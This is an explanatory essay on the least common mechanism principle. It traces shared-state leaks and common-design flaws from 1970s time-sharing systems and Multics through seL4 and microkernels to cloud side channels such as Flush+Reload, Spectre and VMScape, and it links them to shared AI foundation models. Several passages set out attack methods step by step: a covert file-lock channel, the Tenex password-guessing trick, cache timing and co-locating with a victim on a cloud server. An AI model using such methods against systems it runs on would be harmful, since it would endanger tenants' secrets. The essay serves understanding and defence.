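# Least common mechanism: shared foundation models as channels for leakage and common failure

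## What the principle says and why sharing worried its authors

Least common mechanism is a rule for designing secure computer systems. Designers who follow it minimize the parts of a system that several users share and all of them depend on. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published the rule in 1975, in a tutorial on protecting information in computers, and credited it to a 1974 paper by Gerald Popek. They were writing about machines that many people used at once. The same concern about sharing now applies to large AI models, because many products and customers rely on a few of them.

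Suppose two rival engineering firms in 1975 rent time on one computer. Each firm has its own password and files, and the computer refuses any request from one firm to read the other's files. The firms still share the processor, the memory, the disk, the clock and the supervisor, the program that divides the machine among its users (roughly today's operating system kernel). If one firm's program can change any of these in a way that the other firm's program can detect, information can pass between them. Both firms are also exposed to any bug in the supervisor. Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 tutorial, explains that users who suspected each other had to share because separate machines cost too much. Once hardware prices fell, people came to follow the principle by default, often without meaning to.

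### Three arguments in one paragraph

As Saltzer and Schroeder worded it, the rule covers mechanisms "common to more than one user and depended on by all users". They defended it with three arguments in one short paragraph.

One concern is that any shared mechanism could leak information between its users, especially if it contains variables that more than one of them can affect. Its designer therefore has to take great care to prevent accidental leaks.

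Another worry is that someone has to certify a shared mechanism, meaning check that it does what the security policy requires, to the satisfaction of every user. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this "presumably harder" than satisfying one or a few, but they offered no measurement. The argument seems right as far as it goes, since the most demanding user sets the standard. But replacing fifty private routines with one shared routine also reduces fifty checks to one. Economy of mechanism, another principle on the same 1975 list, is to keep the whole design small and simple, which can favour the shared routine. Neumann (2017), in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, warns that such principles can conflict when designers combine them. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their own principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to look again at the design.

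The remaining argument is that users should be able to refuse a function they don't trust. Suppose the computer's operators want to add a function that converts dates. They could build it into the supervisor, where every user's programs call the same copy, or supply it as a library procedure, a piece of code that each user can treat as part of his or her own program. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the library because a user who doubts the date converter can then write a substitute or do without, and a mistake in it cannot harm that user. Users have no such choice about the supervisor. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) kept this example almost word for word in *Principles of Computer System Design* 34 years later.

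The 1975 tutorial also notes that private copies take up storage and that upgrading the routine takes more work as the number of users grows.

### Release, modification and denial

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds by their effect: reading information without authority (release), changing it without authority (modification), and stopping a legitimate user from getting at it (denial of use). A shared mechanism can cause all three without an attacker, as one did in a single afternoon in 1966.

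The computer was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran CTSS, an early system for sharing one machine among many users. *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, a 1991 lecture by its chief designer, Corbató, describes what happened. CTSS gave each user a directory of files and let only one person at a time work in a directory. The system's own files, including the list of passwords and the greeting shown at login, had their own directory. About a dozen programmers had to maintain those files, and they persuaded Corbató to lift the limit for that directory. Everyone had forgotten that the text editor gave its temporary working file the same name every time, which had been harmless while only one person could edit in a directory at a time. Then two programmers edited there at once, one working on the password list and the other on the greeting, and their temporary files were swapped.

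The common mechanism was a single file name, and because of it everyone who logged in over the next 15 or 20 minutes saw the whole password list instead of the greeting. This released the passwords and also modified the greeting file, which now had contents that its editor never put there. The staff then denied everyone use of the system by shutting it down, and spent twelve hours changing every password.

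### Lampson's confinement problem

An accident of this kind is at least noticeable. Two years before the tutorial, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered leaks that are deliberate and hard to notice. A customer runs a service (a program that belongs to someone else, such as a tax calculator) on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from everything except the figures the customer supplies. But the service needs those figures, and its owner may have written it to pass them on. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. If the service miscalculates, the customer can use the wrong results in a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

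Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of and sorted them into channels of three types:

- Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is entitled to receive. The bill is Lampson's example: a service could hide a few bits or tens of bits in the amount it charges.
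- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while another program recovers the pattern from the speed of the machine.

In his most instructive example, a service leaks information to its owner by opening and closing files, without sending a readable message. Many systems have an interlock that prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it. Suppose that the service may read three files which its owner may write. An open file can stand for 1 and a closed file for 0, so the files can be empty. The owner can tell whether the service has a file open by trying to open it for writing, which produces an error if it does.

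One file, "data", carries the bit. The other two, "sendclock" and "receiveclock", keep the programs in step, so that the receiver neither misses a bit nor reads the same one twice. To send a single 1, the programs go through these steps:

| Step | Action | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service opens "data", then "sendclock" | open | open | closed |
| 2 | The owner's program finds "sendclock" open, tries "data", gets an error, records a 1 and opens "receiveclock" | open | open | open |
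| 3 | The service finds "receiveclock" open and closes "sendclock" | open | closed | open |
| 4 | The owner's program finds "sendclock" closed and closes "receiveclock" | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | The service finds "receiveclock" closed and can start on the next bit | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the service leaves "data" closed in step 1, and the owner's program succeeds in opening it in step 2. By repeating the cycle, the service can send a file of any length without breaking any access rule. To prevent this, Lampson proposed that the supervisor copy the file as soon as another program tries to write to it. The confined program keeps reading the copy, and the writer can't tell that anyone was reading the file.

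Lampson classed this as a storage channel because the supervisor stores the state of the lock. Later usage is looser. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, an internal document from the successor to CTSS, gives the same interlock as a "classic" example in its discussion of covert channels. The term "covert channel" now usually means any path that carries information even though nobody built it for communication.

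A confined service must keep no memory between calls, or it could save a customer's data until the service's owner calls. Beyond that, Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is sufficient but, as he admitted, impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the supervisor. His second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs if the customer trusts them or they are also confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

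For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson added masking, under which the customer determines everything the service feeds into them, including the bill. This works like a purchase order, in which the vendor publishes its prices, the buyer works out the sum, and the vendor may turn the order down. For the covert channels, the supervisor has to enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the service down or making pointless disk requests to hide the real ones.

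Somebody has to find and block every channel through the supervisor, the one program that everybody shares. Lampson doubted that a rigorous way to find them all would exist for any system of even moderate complexity, though he still thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible. His argument also gives a good reason for Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for moving functions out of the supervisor, since each function moved leaves one fewer place to search.

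### Slow leaks

For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also mentioned the less demanding option of limiting a channel's capacity, the rate at which it can carry information. The US Defense Department later wrote such limits into its security standard, the Orange Book. One of its middle grades prohibited storage channels faster than one bit per second.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought this tolerance a mistake. They argued that a slow or noisy channel only delays the loss of a secret. In their example, a channel delivers one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question has the sender repeat it and accepts the majority answer. After about five hours, the spy can be 99% confident. They allowed some exceptions, such as tactical information that stops being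 secret before it can leak. Slow channels therefore most threaten secrets that are small and long-lasting. At the permitted one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in a little over two minutes, while a large database would take years.

Guesses about capacity can also be badly wrong. Van Vleck (1990) recalls in *Timing Channels* that in about 1976 he told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen had two programs running on Multics, and text typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later.

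The method, as Saltzer and Kaashoek describe it, relied on a large, rarely used library that all programs shared. A computer of this kind keeps recently used blocks of data, called pages, in memory and leaves the rest on disk. The sending program sent a 1 by reading an agreed page of the library, which brought it into memory, and a 0 by leaving the page alone. The receiver then timed its own read of the page, and a fast read meant 1. Saltzer and Kaashoek put the speed at about one bit per second, but Van Vleck remembers it as the speed of a teletype, which is much faster.

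### Shared state and common design

Mullen's demonstration complicates the advice to prefer libraries. The programs could still signal through a library because the machine kept a single physical copy for everyone. They did not need to alter the library, because whether a page was in memory was enough to carry the signal.

Shared state is something that one user's activity can change and another user's activity can sense. It need not look like a place to keep data. Neumann points to the clock and to shared resources that can run out, such as disk space: when one program fills the disk, every other program can detect that it is full. Shared state can also leak information without the sender's cooperation. A covert channel read this way is called a side channel, and Saltzer and Kaashoek give an early example from a system named Tenex.

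A program on Tenex could take on another user's privileges by supplying that user's password. The supervisor compared the guess with the real password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place the guess in memory so that its first character was the last byte of an existing page and the second fell on a page that did not exist yet. The supervisor went on to the second character only if the first was right, and Tenex then created the missing page. Any program could check whether a page existed, so the attacker could tell whether the first character was right. By shifting the guess along in memory, the attacker could find each character in turn. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, but this method needs at most 104 tries. Tenex's designers confirmed the flaw and seem to have blocked it before anyone used it in a real attack.

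A private copy of a mechanism, in its own memory on its own machine, prevents this sort of leak but does not fix errors in the mechanism itself. In January 2003 a program called Slammer spread across the internet through a bug in two Microsoft database products. A single 404-byte packet could take over a machine, which then sent copies of the packet to random addresses, about 300 a second over a one-megabit connection. The victims ran separate copies of the software on separate computers. The network delivered the attack, but the attack worked on machine after machine because every copy had the same bug.

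That is common design, in which separate copies run the same code, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all, even though nothing passes between them. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy, the library procedure, removes shared state when the copies are private, but it does not remove common design. Of their arguments, only the freedom to refuse helps here, and only for users who exercise it. Slammer's victims did not exercise it, although they were free to run a different database.

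AI services share in both ways. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many applications then use or adapt. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on additional data. A tenant is a customer or account that shares infrastructure with others who do not trust it.

If the two engineering firms used the same AI provider today, they might share a server and its stored intermediate results, which is shared state, and they would share the model's weights, which is common design. If each firm instead ran its own copy of the same public-weights model on its own machine, nothing would pass between them through the server, but an input that made one copy misbehave would probably do the same to the other. The firms would also have less freedom to refuse the shared component.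 A programmer who distrusted a date converter in 1975 could write another, but few firms can train their own foundation model, and fine-tuning starts from the weights a firm may have reason to distrust.

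## Reducing what every user depends on: from the Multics supervisor to microkernels

In 1974 Saltzer, Schroeder and their colleagues at MIT began trying their own advice on Multics, the successor to CTSS, by looking for functions to move out of its supervisor. In *Engineering a security kernel for Multics*, Schroeder described the aim as finding the minimum mechanism that must be correct for the computer to enforce its own access rules. The team called this mechanism the kernel. It came to about 54,000 lines of code, and in *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project*, Schroeder, Clark and colleagues (1977) guessed that a hundred or more programmers had worked on it. An auditor would have had to understand all of it, because an error anywhere in it could in principle expose any user's files.

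### Taking functions out of Multics

About 44,000 of the lines ran in the most privileged part of the supervisor. The other 10,000 belonged to the Answering Service, which checked passwords and kept the accounts. The team's changes would have cut the total roughly in half:

| Change | Lines saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Move the dynamic linker out | 2,000 | Trial version |
| Move part of the name manager out | 1,000 | Trial version |
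| Move most of the Answering Service out | 9,000 | Trial version |
| Move most network control out | 6,000 | Estimate, work unfinished |
| Do part of the start-up work in advance | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Rewrite low-level assembly code in the language PL/I | 8,000 | Estimate from partial rewriting |
| Total | 28,000 | |

Trial versions support the savings on the linker, the name manager and the Answering Service, which total 12,000 lines. Rewriting saves 8,000 lines, but the rewritten parts compile to more than twice as many machine instructions for the same work. Without those 8,000 lines of savings, the kernel shrinks by 37% instead of 52%.

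The dynamic linker shows why line counts can mislead. When one program calls another by name, the linker finds the other program and connects the two. Moving it out of the kernel removed only 4% of the kernel's lines but 11% of the 157 entry points through which users' programs could call the supervisor. Each entry point is a place where a user can pass the supervisor bad data, and the linker was especially exposed because it worked on data that users could alter. A malfunctioning linker might have endangered everyone while it was inside the kernel, but it could not subvert the system's protection once it was outside. Users could also replace it with a linker of their own, which is the freedom that the 1975 tutorial recommended giving them.

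The name manager was complicated largely because it was in the kernel, and its code shrank to a quarter of its size when it was moved out. But the move nearly let information leak. Multics let people use a file even if they had no right to see the directories above it. As long as the supervisor did the whole search, it could return "file found" or "no access" and reveal nothing else. When the user's own program searched one directory at a time, each result could show whether a secret directory existed. Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer (1977), in *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, call the fix an "elegant, if unsatisfying, gimmick". When a program looks up a directory that its user has no right to see, the supervisor always returns a plausible identifier, even if the directory does not exist, and refuses access only at the end of the search.

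The team thought Lampson's confinement problem was too hard to solve at the time and did not try, but it did notice one channel of the kind he described. Multics stored a page full of zeros as only a flag, so when a program read such a page, the supervisor had to allocate real memory and update the storage accounts. A program with only read permission could therefore cause a change that someone else might detect.

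Moving functions out of the kernel had little effect on speed. The linker ran somewhat slower, for reasons the team thought it could fix. The name manager ran somewhat faster, and the Answering Service ran about 3% slower. The biggest slowdown came from a memory manager that the team redesigned but kept in the kernel. It used 50% more processor time to manage pages, almost entirely because of the change of programming language.

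The Air Force, one of the sponsors, suspended work on the wider project in October 1976. By then the project had produced most of the formal specifications for a new kernel, but nobody had verified the specifications or built the kernel. The experiment showed that the team could remove functions without ruining performance, but not whether anyone could have certified the remaining 26,000 lines, which the team still considered a large program. Meanwhile, ordinary development increased the size of the most privileged part of Multics by 48% between a 1974 version and the one in the team's last census.

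### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that the kernel should not impose one secrecy policy on the whole machine, as the military kernels of the time did, because ordinary functions kept needing exemptions. A program that queues print jobs, for example, has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing. The policy forbade a program with high clearance from changing or deleting anything at a lower level, since it could leak secrets that way. Designers therefore made the print program a "trusted process" that could break the rule. Each exemption adds to the code that everyone depends on, so the size of the kernel alone understates how much code someone has to check.

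Rushby's alternative was to design the system as if every component had its own computer. One of his examples is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they reach a network. A "red" component receives the readable text, a "black" component deals with the network, and messages pass between them through an encryption unit. The two also have to exchange packet headers in readable form, so the headers travel through a bypass, where a small program called a censor checks that nothing else gets through. If these parts sit in separate boxes joined only by the intended wires, the censor is the only software that anyone has to check for secrecy.

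A separation kernel reproduces those boxes and wires on a single processor. Each component runs in its own "regime" and should be unable to detect that it is sharing a machine. The regimes still share the processor, the kernel and the permitted channels. The kernel contains no secrecy policy, so it has much less to do.

A British military laboratory had such a kernel running on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, because the regimes shared as little as possible. Each regime had a fixed block of memory, each device belonged to one regime, and no device could write directly to memory. The kernel had no scheduler, so a regime ran until it gave up the processor, and one faulty regime could stop all the others. The designers could accept this because the whole machine served a single purpose.

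Rushby proposed to justify what remained by mathematical proof. Take two regimes, RED and BLACK. Let REDABS be a function that takes the state of the real machine and returns the state that RED would see on a private machine, and let BLACKABS do the same for BLACK. Suppose the real machine performs an operation for RED and moves from state X to state Y. Two conditions must hold:

- REDABS(Y) = REDOP(REDABS(X)), where REDOP is the corresponding operation on RED's private machine. RED gets exactly the result it would have got alone.
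- BLACKABS(Y) = BLACKABS(X). BLACK sees no change.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. Together they describe total isolation, so a system with permitted channels fails them. Rushby dealt with this by cutting the channels on paper. If RED writes to a shared buffer that BLACK reads, the person doing the proof replaces it with two unconnected buffers. If the altered system satisfies the conditions, the buffer was the only channel between the two regimes. The conditions compare states but not how long operations take, so they do not cover signals sent through timing.

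### From Liedtke's microkernels to seL4

Microkernels are meant to support any kind of system, whereas Rushby had small machines with fixed programs in mind. The German computer scientist Jochen Liedtke gave the approach a strict test for what everyone may share, which Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls the minimality principle. It says that the kernel should include nothing that can run outside it in the processor's unprivileged mode. The kernel keeps the machinery for dividing up memory, running programs and passing messages between them, because nothing outside it could provide that machinery. File systems, network software and device drivers become separate programs called servers, so a program that never uses the network does not have to trust the network server.

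Liedtke's L4 kernel had about 6,000 lines of code. Its descendant seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000, and its developers added a much stronger justification than necessity by proving that the C code does what its specification requires and that the compiled program matches the C code. They also proved that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. The confidentiality proof covers information flow and relies on capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program specific rights to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel. If nobody has given two programs a capability that connects them, directly or through others, the kernel will not pass information between them. Whoever configures the system still has to hand out the right capabilities.

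seL4 also does without a common pool of memory. At start-up it hands all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. A program that wants the kernel to create something has to supply the memory from its own share. One program therefore cannot exhaust the kernel's memory to harm another, and no shared total rises and falls for others to watch.

Heiser sets out the limits of the proofs. They assume that the hardware works as documented and that a small amount of assembly code and the start-up code are correct. They apply only to a single processor core. In March 2026 the confidentiality proof did not yet cover 64-bit Arm processors, although Heiser expected it to by the middle of the year. The important gap for least common mechanism is that the proofs cannot rule out leaks through timing, because the formal description of a processor gives the result of each instruction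 but not how long it takes. They would not cover Mullen's trick on Multics, which signalled by making another program's read faster or slower.

### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

In Linux, all this machinery is in one kernel, which had grown to about 26 million lines by 2018. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, asked how much harm that does. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. For each one, they judged what would have happened in an imaginary system with all of Linux's functions built on a microkernel. Their test case was an application that needs the network, the disk and the screen. Two of them scored each flaw separately and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112:

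| Effect of a microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the threat to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the damage to losing one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits the damage, but an attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A crafted packet could make the driver overwrite memory, and because Linux runs drivers inside the kernel, the attacker could take over the whole machine. If the driver ran as a separate server, the flaw would expose only the driver and the few programs that use it. Running a driver separately would not contain a flaw found in a phone's touchscreen driver, because that driver needed access to an internal connection through which an attacker could also replace the start-up software and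 gain control before any kernel was running.

These figures probably overstate the benefits of microkernels. The scores are judgments based on written descriptions, since nobody built the system or ran the attacks. The hypothetical application has no bugs and encrypts its own data where it can, unlike many real programs. Heiser is also one of seL4's developers. The scoring looks slightly inconsistent too, since the text says that one file-system flaw threatens only availability, while the results table also marks it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. Even if the scores contain large errors, many flaws would still matter less when fewer programs depend on the faulty part.

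Most of the 43 flaws in the largest group would still matter, because nearly every application uses a disk, a network or a screen. Moving the file system out of the kernel protects programs that don't use files, but for all other programs the file system remains a common mechanism, though a less powerful one.

### Speed, and the work of building the rest

Crossing each boundary takes time. A program that calls Linux switches into the kernel and back. In a microkernel system, it sends a message to a server and waits for the reply, which doubles those switches and adds two changes of memory space. Early microkernels were so slow that some researchers blamed the design itself, and Biggs and colleagues mention a two-billion-dollar failure at IBM. Liedtke largely answered this objection with L4 in 1993. A message and its reply on L4 typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, well under a microsecond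 on a modern machine.

Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, calculated how much processor time this switching takes on a busy computer. At 61,000 calls a second, with two round trips per call and 1,000 cycles per round trip, it uses 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one core running at three billion cycles a second. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor before speed became a general reason to keep everything in the kernel.

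The labour of building on a microkernel seems harder to dismiss. seL4 comes without a file system, network software or even device drivers. Heiser reports that most successful deployments so far needed help from seL4's creators or several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 are beginning to change this, and the carmaker NIO already uses seL4 in production vehicles.

### Private copies share their bugs

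Private copies of a library still share a design, and flaws in that design are harder to repair. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a Java logging library, repaired a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. An attacker only had to get the library to record a specially written line of text, for instance by typing it into a login form. Java programs usually carry their own copies of such libraries, sometimes buried inside other packages, so the owner of a machine with fifty affected programs might have had to find and replace fifty copies instead of one shared copy. The 1975 tutorial conceded that a common mechanism is better in this respect.

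Private copies of a library do not multiply the work of certifying it, because a proof holds for every identical copy, just as a bug does. The obstacle has been the effort a proof takes. The first proof that seL4's code was correct took 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. Heiser, who blogs as microkerneldude, gives a figure of 11, but it leaves out the reusable tools, which probably explains most of the difference. Effort also grows roughly with the square of a program's size. In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser concluded that verifying Linux was out of the question. Taken literally, the square rule gives about 100 million person-years for Linux.

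AI has since reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with Theorem, a verification company, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), 900 times the length of seL4's first proof.

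The two efforts proved different things, though. seL4's developers showed that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The Claude proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries will not crash, make a memory error or fail one of their own checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 such programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

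Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory past the end of a message. A proof of this kind could have exposed that memory error if the test program reached the faulty code. The Log4j flaw came from a built-in feature, not a memory error. The developers had allowed the library to fetch outside code, and a proof would have caught the mistake only if the specification forbade this.

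The proofs are useful even if nobody trusts Claude. Before they appeared, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. The checker and the model of the processor then become common mechanisms themselves. An error in the processor model could undermine the guarantees for all 123 libraries at once.

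## Processors, hypervisors and graphics chips shared by strangers

Cloud companies rent out computers much as the time-sharing services of 1975 did. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical machine into several virtual machines, which behave like complete computers with their own operating systems. Customers who know nothing about each other rent these virtual machines. Even if the hypervisor has no bugs, the customers share a processor, which keeps traces of the work it has done.

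### How a cache turns memory use into time

Main memory is slow, so processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. They copy it in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes each. Every core (a part of the processor that can run a program by itself) has private caches, and on many chips all the cores share a larger one. One tenant can't read another's lines, but any program can time its own reads, which are faster if the data is already in a cache.

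Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014) used this difference to steal an encryption key. The attack requires the spy and the victim to share a page of memory, such as part of a library's code. Operating systems have shared library code this way since Multics. Some hypervisors also merge pages with identical contents, so two tenants who each installed a private copy of a library can end up sharing one without knowing it.

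The attack repeats three steps:

1. The spy tells the processor to remove one line of the shared page from every cache.
2. The spy waits briefly.
3. The spy reads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the victim used the line during the wait, which brought it back into the shared cache.

On the Intel machine that Yarom and Falkner tested, over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 processor cycles, and reads from the nearest cache took 44. The shared cache is a little slower than the nearest one, so they counted any read under 120 cycles as fast.

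The attack targeted GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. To decrypt a message, GnuPG worked through a secret number one bit at a time. For every bit it squared a value, and if the bit was 1 it also multiplied. The code for squaring and the code for multiplying occupied different lines, so a spy program that watched both could follow the calculation. The sequence "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" means 1, 0, 1. By watching a single decryption or signature, the spy program recovered 98.7% of the key's bits on average when it and GnuPG ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. Both machines were otherwise idle, so the spy program would probably recover fewer bits on a busy cloud server.

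This is Mullen's Multics trick with a cache in place of the disk, and it works without the sender's help. Programmers can defend a library by making it perform the same operations whatever the key is, and cloud companies can stop merging pages. An older attack, Prime+Probe, doesn't need shared pages. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks whether the victim's data has pushed any of it out. This reveals the victim's activity less precisely.

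Mullen's original version also still works. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) showed that timing reads of disk pages on Linux can reveal activity in a neighbouring container or virtual machine. An attacker could identify several actions by users and administrators of a WordPress site.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Flush+Reload shows which cache lines a victim used, so it threatens only programs whose memory accesses depend on a secret. In January 2018, several research groups published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that removed this restriction by exploiting speculative execution.

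Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a table before reading from it. If the table's length has to come from main memory, the processor could lose hundreds of cycles waiting for it. Instead, the processor guesses the result of the check from earlier outcomes and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work that followed from it and goes back, but the cache lines it fetched stay in the cache. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes the wrong path and turns round, leaving footprints in the mud.

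In the simplest form of Spectre, the attacker requests valid positions many times, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests a position far outside the table. The processor briefly reads whatever is there, perhaps part of a password, and later instructions use one bit of it to select which line to fetch. The processor then discards what it read, but the attacker can still learn the bit by timing access to the lines. The attack can work even if the victim's code has no bugs and its normal memory use reveals nothing.

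Another form uses the branch predictor, the circuit that makes the guesses. Every program on a core trains the same predictor, so an attacker in one program can train it to send another program down a path the attacker chooses. The programs therefore share the predictor's state as well as the cache.

Meltdown was narrower than Spectre and easier to fix. Most Intel processors of the time let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory for an instant before blocking it, and the read left traces in the cache. Operating system developers removed most of the kernel from each program's map of memory, which made calls to the kernel slower, and Intel corrected later chips. Spectre has lasted longer because processors get much of their speed from guessing.

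### Getting onto the same machine

These attacks work only from the physical machine the victim is using, and cloud customers don't choose their machines. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) found in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that an attacker still had a fair chance of sharing a target's machine on EC2, Amazon's rental service. They launched 300 virtual machines of five types in three zones and examined their internal network addresses. Each zone had its own range of addresses, and virtual machines of the same type tended to have neighbouring addresses. An attacker could look up a target's internal address from inside EC2, work out its zone and probable type, and rent similar virtual machines until one ran on the same physical machine as the target.

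In some realistic cases, spending a few dollars gave an attacker a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same physical server as a target. A small virtual machine cost 10 cents an hour and a new account could run 20 at once, so running all 20 for an hour cost $2. Once they shared a server with a target, Ristenpart and colleagues could detect only coarse patterns, such as bursts of activity that might correspond to typing. Five years later, the Flush+Reload attack allowed finer measurements.

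Newer services can make it easier for an attacker to get a program onto the same machine as a victim's. In "serverless" computing, customers hand over a small program and the cloud company decides where to run it. The scheduler saves time by favouring machines that are already prepared, for example with the software packages the program needs. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can exploit such a rule by requesting the same packages as the victim. They put programs from different accounts on one machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions, but did not go on to steal anything.

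On Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs close to their users, an attacker could easily end up in the same process as a chosen victim. If the attacker's program requested the victim's web page, the scheduler usually started the victim's program in the attacker's process. Thousands of tenants can share a process, separated only by the rules of the programming language. Cloudflare chose this design because starting a process for each customer would be slow. To guard against Spectre, it had removed programs' means of measuring short times, mainly by freezing the clock while a program calculates.

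Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose team included Cloudflare staff, got round this in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* by using a clock on another computer. Messages to that clock arrive with errors of up to a few milliseconds, while a cached and an uncached read differ by a few billionths of a second. The team therefore used a pattern of reads that Stephen Röttger and Artur Janc had discovered earlier, which keeps hitting or keeps missing the cache depending on one initial event. They repeated the pattern until the difference was large enough for the remote clock to measure. On Cloudflare's live system, they read a login token that they had planted in a second program of their own. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the rate of a 2021 version, with 99.16% accuracy. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously, and has since added hardware barriers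 between tenants' memory.

### VMScape and its successors

Virtual machines separate tenants more firmly than Cloudflare's shared process did, but a tenant can use the branch predictor to attack across that boundary too. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on a common Linux setup in which the hypervisor has two parts. KVM runs inside the kernel, and QEMU, an ordinary program, imitates devices such as disks for each virtual machine. Existing defences protected the kernel from a predictor that a tenant had trained, but they left QEMU exposed.

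SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. The researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes. Such keys are usually 16 to 64 bytes long, so the researchers must have spent most of that time searching for the key.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists as affected every generation of AMD's Zen chips, Hygon's related chips, and, from Intel, some Skylake chips, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer. The complete attack has been demonstrated only on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Xen, a rival hypervisor, does not have the same weakness. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, quotes an explanation that Xen's virtual machines send requests through queues, so the code that imitates devices is much less likely to run on the core that the attacker has just trained.

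Linux now clears the predictor before QEMU runs. Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured how much this slows network traffic between a virtual machine and its host on a recent Intel server. Across 21 tests, the median loss of speed was 2.2% and the worst was 12.5%. Gupta, an Intel engineer, proposed clearing only the predictor's record of recent branches, which reduced the worst loss to 3.8%. This faster method suits newer Intel chips, where that record is the source of the problem. It would not be enough for AMD's chips, and Gupta's figures don't cover the slowdown there.

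More attacks followed in 2026. *Spectre is Back* (Privacy Guides, 2026) describes Interrupt Injection, which exploits the short gap between clearing the predictor and the protected code using it. The attack uses interrupts, the signals that make a processor break off to deal with something else. It let an ordinary program on an Intel or AMD machine read kernel memory with 91.97% accuracy, even with all the modern defences against this kind of Spectre switched on. In September, the research group VUSec disclosed another variant, Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that it targets compilers that translate code while a program is running, such as those in web browsers.

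Some tenants distrust the cloud company as well as their neighbours. AMD sells them confidential virtual machines, whose memory is supposed to be unreadable even to the host. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two attacks on these machines in November. *SKYFALL* traces one of them to a shortcut in the cache. To find data quickly, the processor compares short codes computed from memory addresses, and different addresses can have the same code. A malicious host can choose an address whose code matches the protected data's and recover what the virtual machine left behind.

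### When isolation breaks

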